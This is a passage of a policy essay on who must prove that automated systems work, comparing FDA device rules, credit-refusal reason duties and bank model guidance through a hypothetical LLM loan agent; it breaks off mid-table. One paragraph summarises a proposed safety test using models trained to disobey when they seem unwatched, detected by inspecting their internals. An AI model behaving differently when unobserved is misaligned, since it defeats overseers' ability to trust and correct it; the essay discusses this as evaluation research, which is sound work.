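# Requiring proof that an AI system works: credit refusals, bank models, medical devices and language-model agents

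## Who must prove what before an automated system is relied on

Banks, clinics and public bodies use automated systems to make decisions about people. The law can let these systems run and intervene when someone shows that one has done harm. Alternatively, it can require the organisation that builds or uses a system to supply evidence that it works, or to give the true reasons for its decisions, whether or not anyone has complained. In the United States, rules or official guidance of this second kind cover medical devices, credit refusals and banks' statistical models, though the requirements differ considerably. Regulators wrote most of them with fixed inputs and repeatable outputs in mind, which are both missing from systems built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text).

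In a hypothetical case, a bank licenses a language model from a vendor and builds a loan agent around it. The agent reads personal loan applications, writes to applicants for missing documents, and refuses some applications. Six months after launch, the bank's complaints department has upheld no complaints about the agent, and a manager proposes letting it handle larger loans too.

### What six months without an upheld complaint shows

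The lack of complaints makes gross, frequent and visible failure unlikely. If the agent had demanded documents that do not exist, or refused everyone with a hyphenated surname, somebody would probably have complained and the bank would have had to agree.

To conclude anything more, the bank has to rely on assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a clean result on tests for dangerous capabilities in advanced AI supports a conclusion beyond those tests only if the developer can state and justify the assumptions that connect the two. The paper is about catastrophic risk, but the same reasoning applies quite well to a complaints log. To infer "no serious errors" from "no upheld complaint", the bank must assume that applicants can recognise an error, that those who recognise one will complain, and that whoever handles the complaint can tell a wrong refusal from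 a right one.

A lending agent can make errors that never appear in a six-month record of upheld complaints. Suppose the agent mistakes a self-employed applicant's quarterly income for her annual income and refuses her. Her letter gives insufficient income as the reason, which sounds plausible, and she never sees the figure the agent used. Another applicant gives up after the third request for the same bank statement, and the bank records the application as withdrawn. A man who receives a loan he cannot repay has no reason to complain, and he may not default within six months. If the agent asks people from one district for more paperwork than others, no single applicant can notice the pattern. If the complaints staff work from the agent's own summary of each file, they will see the same misread income presented as fact. The record also omits any complaints that the bank wrongly rejected.

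There are standard ways to calculate what error rate a run of cases without errors can rule out, but they apply only if someone has checked the cases, and nobody has checked these.

### Burden, standard and affirmative evidence

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties that are easy to confuse. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished them in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the duty to present evidence, and the burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. In that case, moving the burden of persuasion changed the ruling. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, disputed the education plan that a Maryland school district had drawn up for him. An administrative law judge found the evidence close, placed the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to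 the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, as the party seeking relief, which is the usual default in American civil law. It also remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced.

With automated systems, the more common problem is that there is no evidence at all, and that is when the duty to produce it matters most. Courts do not look for facts on their own. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that the burden of proof divides the task of presenting evidence between the parties, and that the party with the burden loses if nobody presents any. That party also loses if the evidence falls short. Six months of silence about the loan agent would therefore be enough for the bank to win if applicants had to show that the agent is unreliable, but it would barely help the bank if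 the bank had to show that the agent is reliable.

The best-known reason to depart from the default and put the burden on the bank is that it is unfair to make a party prove facts that only its opponent knows. In the Schaffer case, the U.S. Supreme Court called this the parents' most plausible argument but rejected it because the statute already gave parents ways to get the facts, such as a right to examine the school's records and to obtain an independent evaluation of their child. The argument is stronger for an applicant who has only a refusal letter than it was for the Schaffers. However, it does not clearly justify putting the burden on the bank, since the vendor holds some of the facts about the model.

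The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden, is a separate question from who bears the burden. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor had the undisputed burden of showing that its sales representatives were exempt from the law on overtime pay. The lower courts had required "clear and convincing" evidence, but the Supreme Court held that the ordinary civil standard was enough. That standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim is more likely true than not. The employees had argued for the stricter standard partly because employers control much of the evidence. The Court rejected that argument, and on its reasoning, control of the evidence may be a reason to shift the burden but does not also call for a higher standard of proof.

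Regulators often set their standards in other units, such as the expected frequency of an accident. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of American nuclear reactors, whose designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Someone who knows that the burden of proof is on the bank therefore still needs to know what standard the bank must meet.

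The same paper proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to show regulators that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds. Wasil and colleagues focus on biological weapons and loss of human control, with an illustrative threshold of 1 in 100,000 for each. These risks are very different from those of personal loans, but the idea of affirmative evidence applies to both: evidence that a system does what its developer or user claims, as distinct from a lack of reported errors. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Parts had eroded on earlier flights in a way the design did not anticipate, and those flights had returned safely. Feynman argued that this did not guarantee the next flight would be safe as long as the engineers did not completely understand the erosion.

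To gather affirmative evidence about the loan agent, the bank could draw a random sample of past applications, both approved and refused, and give the original documents to experienced loan officers who cannot see what the agent decided. The officers decide each case, and the bank examines every disagreement. This gives the bank an estimate of how often the agent is wrong, which the complaints log cannot provide, although the estimate is imperfect because the officers will also make mistakes.

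### Why an agent is harder to pin down than a scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for a fixed list of facts, such as income, existing debt and repayment history, and compare the total with a cut-off. An analyst can list every permitted input, and the same facts always give the same total. The analyst can therefore say in advance what the scorecard should do and then check whether it does.

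An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task in several steps, using tools that act on other systems. The model only produces text. Software around it treats some of that text as instructions, such as to open a file, send an email or enter a decision. The software carries out each instruction and returns the result to the model as new text, and this repeats until the task is done.

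Applicants send the loan agent payslips, photographs of bank statements, and perhaps a letter explaining that a divorce accounts for last year's missed payments, and no one can list in advance everything that might arrive. The output also varies, and two runs on the same file can differ in wording and sometimes in the decision. Regulators of medical devices face the same difficulties. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), a report on a discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), contrasts conventional software with systems that accept open-ended requests, perform several tasks and respond differently to similar inputs.

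An agent's early mistake can lead to a wrong decision even if it carries out every later step correctly. If it misreads a date, for example, it may ask for the wrong document, receive it, and refuse the applicant because the right one is missing. Small error rates also add up over many steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time completes all 20 without a mistake only about 82% of the time, if errors are independent. That figure is a rough guide at best, because real errors are seldom independent and some are harmless or corrected later.

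Finally, the bank does not own the model. In regulatory terms, the vendor is the model's developer and the bank is its deployer, the party that puts a system to use on others. The bank is also the developer of the software around the model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods that the bank would have if it had built the model. The problem continues after purchase. According to the law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), device makers may have to monitor both their product and the foundation model, the general-purpose model beneath it.

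Complexity and risk are different things. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners in a November 2026 framework that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. The OCC (2026) considers what an agent has the power to do more important than how sophisticated its technology is. The loan agent is hard to specify and also has the power to turn people down.

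### Four questions that tell the regimes apart

The manufacturer carries the burden of proof for a medical device. For credit refusals and bank models, the bank carries it, even when a vendor built the system that needs explaining. Under an approach based on harm, the burden falls on whoever brings the case.

Proving that an AI system works can mean proving that it is safe, that it is beneficial, that it gives its true reasons, or that it is soundly managed. Evidence for one of these may be nearly useless for another. An agent might refuse the right people but misstate its reasons, or it might report its reasons truthfully when they are foolish. A bank can run an exemplary testing programme on a model that turns out to be mediocre.

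Proof can be required before use, at each decision, or continuously, and regulators can accept less at one stage in return for more at another. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks for comments on evidence both before and after a device reaches the market. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the paper raises the question of whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before marketing in return for greater reliance on monitoring afterwards.

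There remains the matter of who judges the evidence: an outside agency, a court, or reviewers on the bank's own payroll.

| Approach | Who carries the burden | What must be shown | When | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device authorisation | The manufacturer | That the device is safe and effective for its intended use, or as safe and effective as one already on the market | Before marketing, with further duties afterwards | The FDA |
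| Reasons for refusing credit | The lender | The principal reasons that in fact produced the refusal | At each refusal | Regulators and courts |
| Bank model risk management | The bank, for vendors' models too | Sound management: a clear purpose, testing, known limits, monitoring | Generally before first use, then continuously | The bank's own independent reviewers, then its supervisors |
| Action on observed harm | The injured person or the enforcing agency | That the system caused harm or broke a law | After the event | Courts and agencies |

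The word "burden" fits the row on bank models only loosely. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators say that their guidance sets no enforceable standards and that departing from it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, although unsafe practices or breaches of law still may. They also exclude generative and agentic AI from its scope, and therefore the loan agent. The OCC framework for examiners covers such systems, including their use in credit decisions. But *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks ("super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI). The table shows where this approach to models would put the burden, not what the loan agent's owner must do today.

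### Proof in the regulator's sense

A mathematical proof shows that a statement follows from its premises in every case the statement covers. Researchers prove such statements about neural networks, for example that small changes to an input will not alter the output. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of safety properties for the most advanced systems. To prove that the loan agent treats the letter about the divorce correctly, someone would first have to state formally what correct treatment means, and no bank has such a statement. One could plausibly prove that the surrounding software never sends a refusal without recording a reason, but that would not prove the reason is a good one.

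Every regime in the table requires evidence judged against some standard, not a mathematical proof. For a device or a bank model, that evidence is tied to an intended use, meaning the stated task, users and setting for which the system is shown to work. The Federal Reserve advises banks to begin developing a model with a clear statement of its purpose. It warns that use beyond that purpose brings additional risk, and acknowledges that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. Moving the agent on to larger loans, as the manager plans, would be a new intended use, so it would require new evidence even if someone had checked every decision of the past six months and found nothing wrong.

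There are four positions on a case like this. The first is that the bank or its vendor should prove that the agent works before it deals with any applicants, much as device makers must. The second is that the focus should be on individual decisions, and everyone refused should be told the true reasons. The third, which comes from bank supervision, is that people with the independence and standing to force changes should test the agent continuously. The fourth is that regulators should wait for observed harm and act on that.

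They disagree partly about values and partly about what evidence can show. The questions about evidence include how much a clean test record proves, whether explanations produced after a decision match what actually produced it, and whether a language model can report why it decided as it did. Another is what a bank could show about an agent that works in many steps and runs on a model the vendor may update next month.

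## The case for proof before use: medical devices

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It can destroy sight, but most patients notice nothing in its early stages. Suppose a clinic screens for it with a program that misses one case in three. The patients it misses go home reassured. They have no way of knowing about the error, so they do not complain, and the clinic, like the bank, sees no sign of the problem in its complaints log. By the time these patients' vision blurs, some of the damage may be permanent.

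The case for requiring proof before use rests on situations like this one. The manufacturer knows which images it trained the program on and where the program did badly in development. The patient doesn't know these things, and usually the doctor doesn't either. Compensation also can't restore lost sight. Lawsuits and reputation may be enough to keep manufacturers careful when people can recognise a bad product and money can repair the harm, but neither condition is met here, so they offer little protection.

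Requiring proof before sale also gives manufacturers a reason to run trials. A trial is expensive and may go badly, so a manufacturer that can sell without one has a reason to avoid it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, describe health-care start-ups whose investors care far more about regulatory clearance than about clinical benefit. Without a requirement for proof, hospitals can end up with tools that work poorly. The same paper gives the example of a widely used model from the software company Epic, meant to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), which missed 67% of patients who had it while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital.

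### From drugs to devices

A 1938 US law required drug manufacturers to send the FDA evidence of safety, but let them start selling if the agency did not object in time. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off general sale in the United States by repeatedly asking for better safety data. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which require manufacturers to get FDA approval before selling a drug and to show that it is effective as well as safe. The most far-reaching part of the reform was the demand for controlled studies of effectiveness, even though thalidomide's failure was one of safety.

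Most medical devices could still go on sale without such a review until the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which followed injuries to many women from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive. Congress did not simply copy the drug rules, because devices range from tongue depressors to pacemakers, and a clinical trial of a tongue depressor would be wasteful.

### What "reasonable assurance" means

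A device must offer "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". In *PMA Clinical Studies*, the FDA explains how it applies this standard under the regulation 21 CFR 860.7. A device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. Both depend on the stated use, so a device can meet the standard for one group of patients and fail it for another.

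A manufacturer may submit any evidence, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". That includes well-controlled investigations, weaker studies with partial or no controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant experience with a device already on the market. It excludes isolated case reports, random experience, unsupported opinion and reports with too little detail to evaluate. Six months without an upheld complaint about the loan agent would probably count as random experience.

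Evidence of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled investigations. These need a clear objective, a way of choosing subjects that limits bias, a comparison with a control, and a suitable analysis. They also need a test device that is "standardized in its composition or design and performance". A hip implant easily meets that condition, but the loan agent would have difficulty meeting it because it depends on a vendor's model.

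### Three classes and three routes

How much a manufacturer has to show depends on the device's risk class. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 860* (2024), a device belongs in class I if general controls, such as registration, record-keeping and rules against misbranding, provide reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance testing, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. Class III is for devices whose risks are too serious or too poorly understood for those controls to be enough.

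Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the manufacturer to supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most class II devices instead need clearance under section 510(k) of the statute. For this, the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety or effectiveness question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

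A new kind of device has no predicate. In *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA explains that a device it finds not to be equivalent goes into class III, whatever its risk. The De Novo route is for novel devices of low to moderate risk that would otherwise be put in that class. The manufacturer makes a direct case that the device is safe and effective, and if the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type with its own special controls. Later devices can then use the first one as a predicate.

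Substantial equivalence is a weaker claim than direct proof of benefit. It means that one product is about as good as another, which is reassuring only if someone has shown that the other is good. Many predicates were never tested that way. The FDA's clearance letter for a later version of a retinal screening program, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR v2.3*, still refers to equivalence with devices on the market before 28 May 1976, when the amendments became law. Small losses can also accumulate. If each new device could miss one more case in a hundred than its predicate and still pass as equivalent, the tenth new device could miss ten more in a hundred than the original.

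The 510(k) route can reasonably be defended when a manufacturer makes a small change to a well-understood device, because a full trial would cost a great deal and teach very little. But almost all medical AI takes this route, including products that use recent technology. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. Alshahrani also cites earlier research that traced the predicates of many AI devices back to devices without AI.

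### A trial that carried the burden

IDx-DR, made by the Iowa company IDx, checks photographs of the retina for more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018, the agency's first authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The central evidence was a trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

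Between January and July 2017, researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten primary care practices around the United States. Employees of the practices, who had never photographed an eye, took the pictures after four hours of training. The program checked whether the four images were good enough, prompted the employees to take new ones if they were not, and then reported whether it had detected the disease.

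During the same visit, a professional photographer took a scan that measures the thickness of the retina and used another camera to take wide-angle stereo photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina. A specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images. Three experienced readers examined each set of photographs without seeing the program's results, and the majority decided the grade. An outside contractor froze the software before the trial began and kept the program, the images and the results out of IDx's reach until the data were final, so the company could not adjust its product in response to mistakes.

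The investigators chose in advance to measure sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the program clears. After discussion with the FDA, they set performance goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The formal statistical test was easier to pass. It required the trial to rule out both a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% risk of a false pass on each.

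The program flagged 173 of the 198 people who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. In the analysis planned in advance, estimated sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The specificity figure includes a correction because, partway through the trial, the investigators began seeking out patients with poor blood-sugar control to find enough cases. Both estimates beat the goals. The abstract's statement that the system "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints" is true of the estimates but easy to misread, because the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial therefore gave strong evidence that the true sensitivity is above 75% and much weaker evidence that it is above 85%.

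These figures exclude some participants. Of the 892 who completed every procedure, 40 lacked a full grading from Wisconsin, and the program could not get usable images from another 33. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if all 40 missing gradings had contradicted the program, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, still enough to pass the formal test. Ten of the 33 people without usable images had the disease, so the product's instructions tell clinics to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist.

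An almost identical version of the program had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. A developer relying on that result would have expected the program to miss about 3 cases in 100, but in the clinics it missed about 13. This ten-point drop is perhaps the best argument in the paper for field trials. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute it to novice photographers, a less selected group of patients, and graders who could see more of the retina than the program could.

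This trial is a good example of affirmative evidence. The company stated its claim before seeing the data, then ran a test that the product could have failed. It tested the finished product with the kind of staff who would use it, against a reference standard that was better than the product. The trial still has limits. IDx paid for it, and the authors' affiliations include the company. The investigators could fully analyse results from only 12 Asian participants, far too few to show how well the program works for Asian patients. Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the reference standard. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for this disease, IDx-DR's sensitivity in a Dutch study was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another.

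The FDA authorised only what the trial had tested. Its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the product to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. The agency considered a missed case a tolerable risk, partly because the disease progresses slowly and the next screening may catch it. It also wrote special controls for every later device of this type. Manufacturers must supply clinical data gathered under the expected conditions of use, test how results vary between users and cameras, and describe which software changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that a competitor, AEYE-DS, was cleared as substantially equivalent in November 2022. This was the weaker route, but the controls introduced with IDx-DR meant that AEYE-DS still needed clinical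 data. How much a 510(k) clearance proves therefore depends heavily on the special controls for that type of device.

### How typical is that trial?

Several groups have searched public records for similar evidence on other AI devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) looked for any clinical performance study. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) covered only radiology but recorded what kind of testing each manufacturer reported. Abulibdeh and colleagues made the most recent count, looking for registered trials and following them through to publication.

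| Review | Devices | Evidence sought | Devices with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | Any clinical performance study | 505 (56%) |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 in radiology, to June 2024 | Clinical testing | 208 (29%) |
| | | Testing with a human operator | 56 (8%) |
| | | Prospective testing | 33 (5%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | A linked registered trial | 34 (2.5%) |
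| | | A linked peer-reviewed publication | 12 (0.9%) |
| | | A trial measuring patient outcomes | 3 (0.2%) |

The percentages vary so much mainly because the reviews counted different kinds of evidence. The lowest ones need careful interpretation. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials by following links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any unlinked trial, and 34 is best read as a minimum. They also used a strict definition of patient outcomes, such as deaths, strokes or quality of life. IDx-DR would not meet it, because its trial measured how well the program detects disease and did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight. Some devices on the list hardly need an outcome trial. Alshahrani found that about a quarter of the authorisations were for imaging equipment, such as scanners and ultrasound machines, with built-in AI functions.

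The figures in the middle of the table are harder to dismiss. Windecker and colleagues found 218 devices whose documents explicitly stated that nobody had done a clinical performance study. Among the 505 devices with a study, only 12 reported a randomised one, and about half did not give the design. Radiologists normally use these products as aids, yet Sivakumar and colleagues found that few manufacturers had reported testing them with human users.

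The FDA may have seen more evidence than the thin public record shows, because manufacturers also submit confidential files. But clinics choosing a product mostly have to rely on the public summaries. Salih, Díaz and colleagues searched 1,105 of these summaries for evidence on six qualities, including fairness, robustness and explainability (*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, 2026). They found nothing relevant in 586 and set those aside. Of the remaining 519, a quarter had evidence on fairness, and 18 described a method for explaining the device's output.

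Supporters of proof before use often cite medical devices as an example of the approach in practice. The manufacturer always bears the burden of proof, but the standard of proof varies greatly, and for most medical AI it is well below the one IDx met.

### Extending the approach to AI in general

Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, proposed a regulator modelled on the FDA in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Most software would not need premarket review, but developers of certain complex and dangerous algorithms would have to show that the product was safe and effective for its intended use, and that there were adequate measures against harmful misuse. Tutt also wanted the agency to develop standards and build technical expertise, which courts are poorly placed to do because they decide one dispute at a time.

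In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue for licences that would require a firm to demonstrate, before deployment, that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. This covers more than the device standard, since an accurate system could still be refused a licence if its purpose was illegitimate or if the people it judged had no way to get mistakes corrected. Their case, like the argument about patients, draws on a record of foreseeable harms for which the victims had little or no recourse.

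Proposals about catastrophic risk go further, because some disasters would leave nobody to compensate. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, would require companies to demonstrate safety before developing the most powerful permitted systems, and would prohibit anything above a cap on computing power. Miotti objects that AI companies' voluntary policies reverse the burden of proof, since development continues until an auditor shows that a model is dangerous. Wasil and colleagues propose risk thresholds for which regulators would choose both the risks and the acceptable levels.

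### The European Union's version

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a general law requiring proof before use. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the Act's word for the developer) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

As adopted, the Act lets providers assess their own systems for nearly all the uses on its high-risk list, including hiring, access to education and judging whether individuals are creditworthy. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, may do so only if they have fully applied recognised technical standards. Otherwise they need an independent assessor, called a notified body. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if device law already requires a notified body to check the product,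 and that body then checks the Act's requirements too.

If the bank in the example were European, the provider that built its loan agent would have to document that the agent met the requirements, but no outsider would have to agree before the first applicant was refused. The provider would carry the burden of proof and would also be the first to judge whether it had met that burden. Authorities can demand the documentation later and penalise a false declaration, but this is a much weaker check than an FDA reviewer's power to keep a device off the market.

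The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set starting dates of August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the Act's current text may give later dates.

### What would count as proof for a general-purpose system?

The most serious objection to extending the device model is that nobody knows what such proof would look like for a system that can do almost anything. IDx could run its trial because its program answers one question with two possible answers, and specialists agree on how to grade them. The program is also very consistent. In a separate study, 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, with different operators and cameras, and for 23 of them every usable set of images gave the same result. A general-purpose language model lacks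 that consistency. It also has no single question to answer, so asking for its sensitivity makes no sense without specifying what it is supposed to detect.

Wasil and colleagues suggest three sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its internal workings and the way its developer trained it. Behavioural tests provide stronger evidence when the inputs are more numerous, varied and realistic. For internal workings, they propose a test in which someone prepares a set of models that behave identically on chosen inputs, but trains some of them to disobey when they seem to be unwatched. The developer must identify those models using only tools that inspect the inside of a model. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on the inner mechanisms of models whose findings could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

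Miotti makes a related criticism of the tests AI companies use to look for dangerous capabilities. The tests would need a complete list of dangerous scenarios, and none exists. This is a good criticism, but it also applies to Miotti's own proposal, because a developer trying to prove safety would need the same list.

One reply is that a burden of proof exists to settle cases where the evidence is missing, so a developer who can't show that a system works may not release it, whether the product is bad or the science is immature. This position is consistent, and it may well be right where the feared harm is a catastrophe. But a requirement that nobody can currently meet works as a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one, including the loss of whatever good the system would have done. That defence looks hopeless for a model that drafts letters.

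For most purposes, it is better to require proof for each use of a general-purpose model than for the model itself. The FDA already works this way with medical devices. The bank could, for instance, claim only that its agent correctly identifies which documents are missing from a personal loan application. A blind check of sampled files would be a good test of that claim, with loan officers in the role of the Wisconsin readers.

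A loan refusal is harder to test. Experienced loan officers disagree with one another. Repayment is the obvious alternative standard, but the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The consequences of an error also differ. When IDx-DR wrongly flags a patient, an eye specialist examines the patient and finds the mistake, so the patient does not need to know what in the photographs led to the flag. An applicant whom the loan agent wrongly refuses may get no second examination, and will have trouble asking for one without knowing why they were refused.

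## The case for true reasons in each decision: refusals of credit

A bank that refuses a loan knows which facts counted against the applicant, and the applicant can tell whether they are correct. The self-employed woman whose income the loan agent misread would have spotted the error at once if the bank had shown her the figure.

Supporters of a duty to give reasons hold that a lender must tell every applicant it refuses which factors actually decided the case. A plausible but false reason sends the applicant to fix the wrong thing and can conceal an illegal motive. The duty suits credit better than it would suit eye screening, because most people can check a statement about their own income or debts, whereas a patient with early retinopathy can't check the program's result, however clearly the clinic explains it.

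The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress amended it to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The senators who reported on the amendment expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals. They also expected rejected applicants to learn where their credit was weak and to get mistakes corrected. The prediction about discrimination is the least certain, since a lender willing to discriminate may also be willing to give false reasons.

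### What a lender must tell the applicant

Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes, puts the Act into effect. Section 1002.9 covers notices of refusal. According to the CFPB's official commentary on that section, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it can give its reasons straight away or tell the applicant how to ask for them. If the applicant asks within 60 days, the lender must give its reasons within 30 days of the request. The same duties apply when a lender closes a customer's account, worsens its terms or turns down a request for a higher limit. The law calls all of these "adverse actions".

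The lender must give the principal reasons for the refusal, and they must be specific. It can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

The most demanding rule is that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car lowered the score enough to be a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must list it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

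Many lenders combine a scorecard with human judgement. Under the commentary, if the scorecard alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the applicant passed the scorecard but a loan officer refused them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score was borderline and the officer then refused the applicant, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the officer's review.

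An LLM agent has no obvious place in this scheme. Regulation B treats every method other than a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", so the loan agent would presumably count as that. For judgmental systems, the commentary refers to the factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. That phrase was clearly written with a loan officer in mind, but the general rule about factors actually considered is not limited to people. After an agent has read forty pages of documents, it is difficult to find out what it considered, because the explanation it writes may not be reliable.

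The rules would help some of the loan agent's applicants more than others. Under the commentary, a lender can skip the notice only if the applicant expressly withdraws. The applicant who was asked three times for the same bank statement had only stopped replying, but the bank marked the file as withdrawn. The bank therefore owed the applicant either a decision or a written notice of what was missing. If the file already held enough information for a decision, the bank could not give incompleteness as its reason for refusing.

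The rule protects the self-employed woman less. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, the CFPB says a notice may list "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The agent did consider the woman's income, so a letter that gives insufficient income as the reason arguably complies, and the commentary does not require the bank to state the figure it used. This is a serious gap in a rule that is supposed to let people correct mistakes. One extra line giving the income figure would have shown her what had gone wrong.

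### When a reason is too vague

In September 1980 Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old in New Orleans, applied for $12,000 of credit towards a $15,000 BMW. The dealership sent the application to General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), a finance company. GMAC obtained a credit bureau report that wrongly listed one of Fischl's two current jobs as past employment and a Sears account in good standing as only an inquiry. A GMAC credit supervisor decided that Fischl's credit history was too short and too thin, with no record of sustained monthly payments as large as those the car would require. GMAC refused him with a form letter that gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". It had marked "disclosure inapplicable" in the space for information from outside sources.

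The trial court ruled for GMAC because its phrase closely resembled one on the official sample form, "insufficient credit references". The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that decision in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983). It argued, among other things, that the official wording suggests too few references, while GMAC's suggests something wrong with them. This distinction is thin, and few applicants would notice it.

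The court's other argument is much better. It reasoned that even if the phrases meant the same thing, Fischl could not tell from GMAC's letter what the company wanted. A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that many things could fit that description. Fischl could not use the letter to improve his application, correct the credit bureau's mistakes or judge whether GMAC had discriminated against him. Staff gave him fuller reasons when he telephoned, but the Fifth Circuit held that this did not make up for the defective letter. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider damages.

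It is still hard to say how specific a reason has to be. In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (Eastern District of Missouri, 1986), a rejected applicant argued that the reason "type of credit reference" did not tell her she had lost points for having neither a major bank card nor a gas card. Her argument fits the purpose of the Act well. But the commentary explicitly accepts "length of residence", which likewise names a factor without explaining how it counted. A lender can therefore follow the commentary's example without telling the applicant how the factor counted against her.

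### Two correct answers from one scorecard

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with four factors and a pass mark of 125, and refuses an applicant who scores 85. One factor, credit utilisation, is the share of her credit limits that she is already using. Another, inquiries, reflects how often lenders have recently checked her record. The system is transparent, and anyone with the table below can reproduce the decision.

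The commentary describes two ways to select the principal reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
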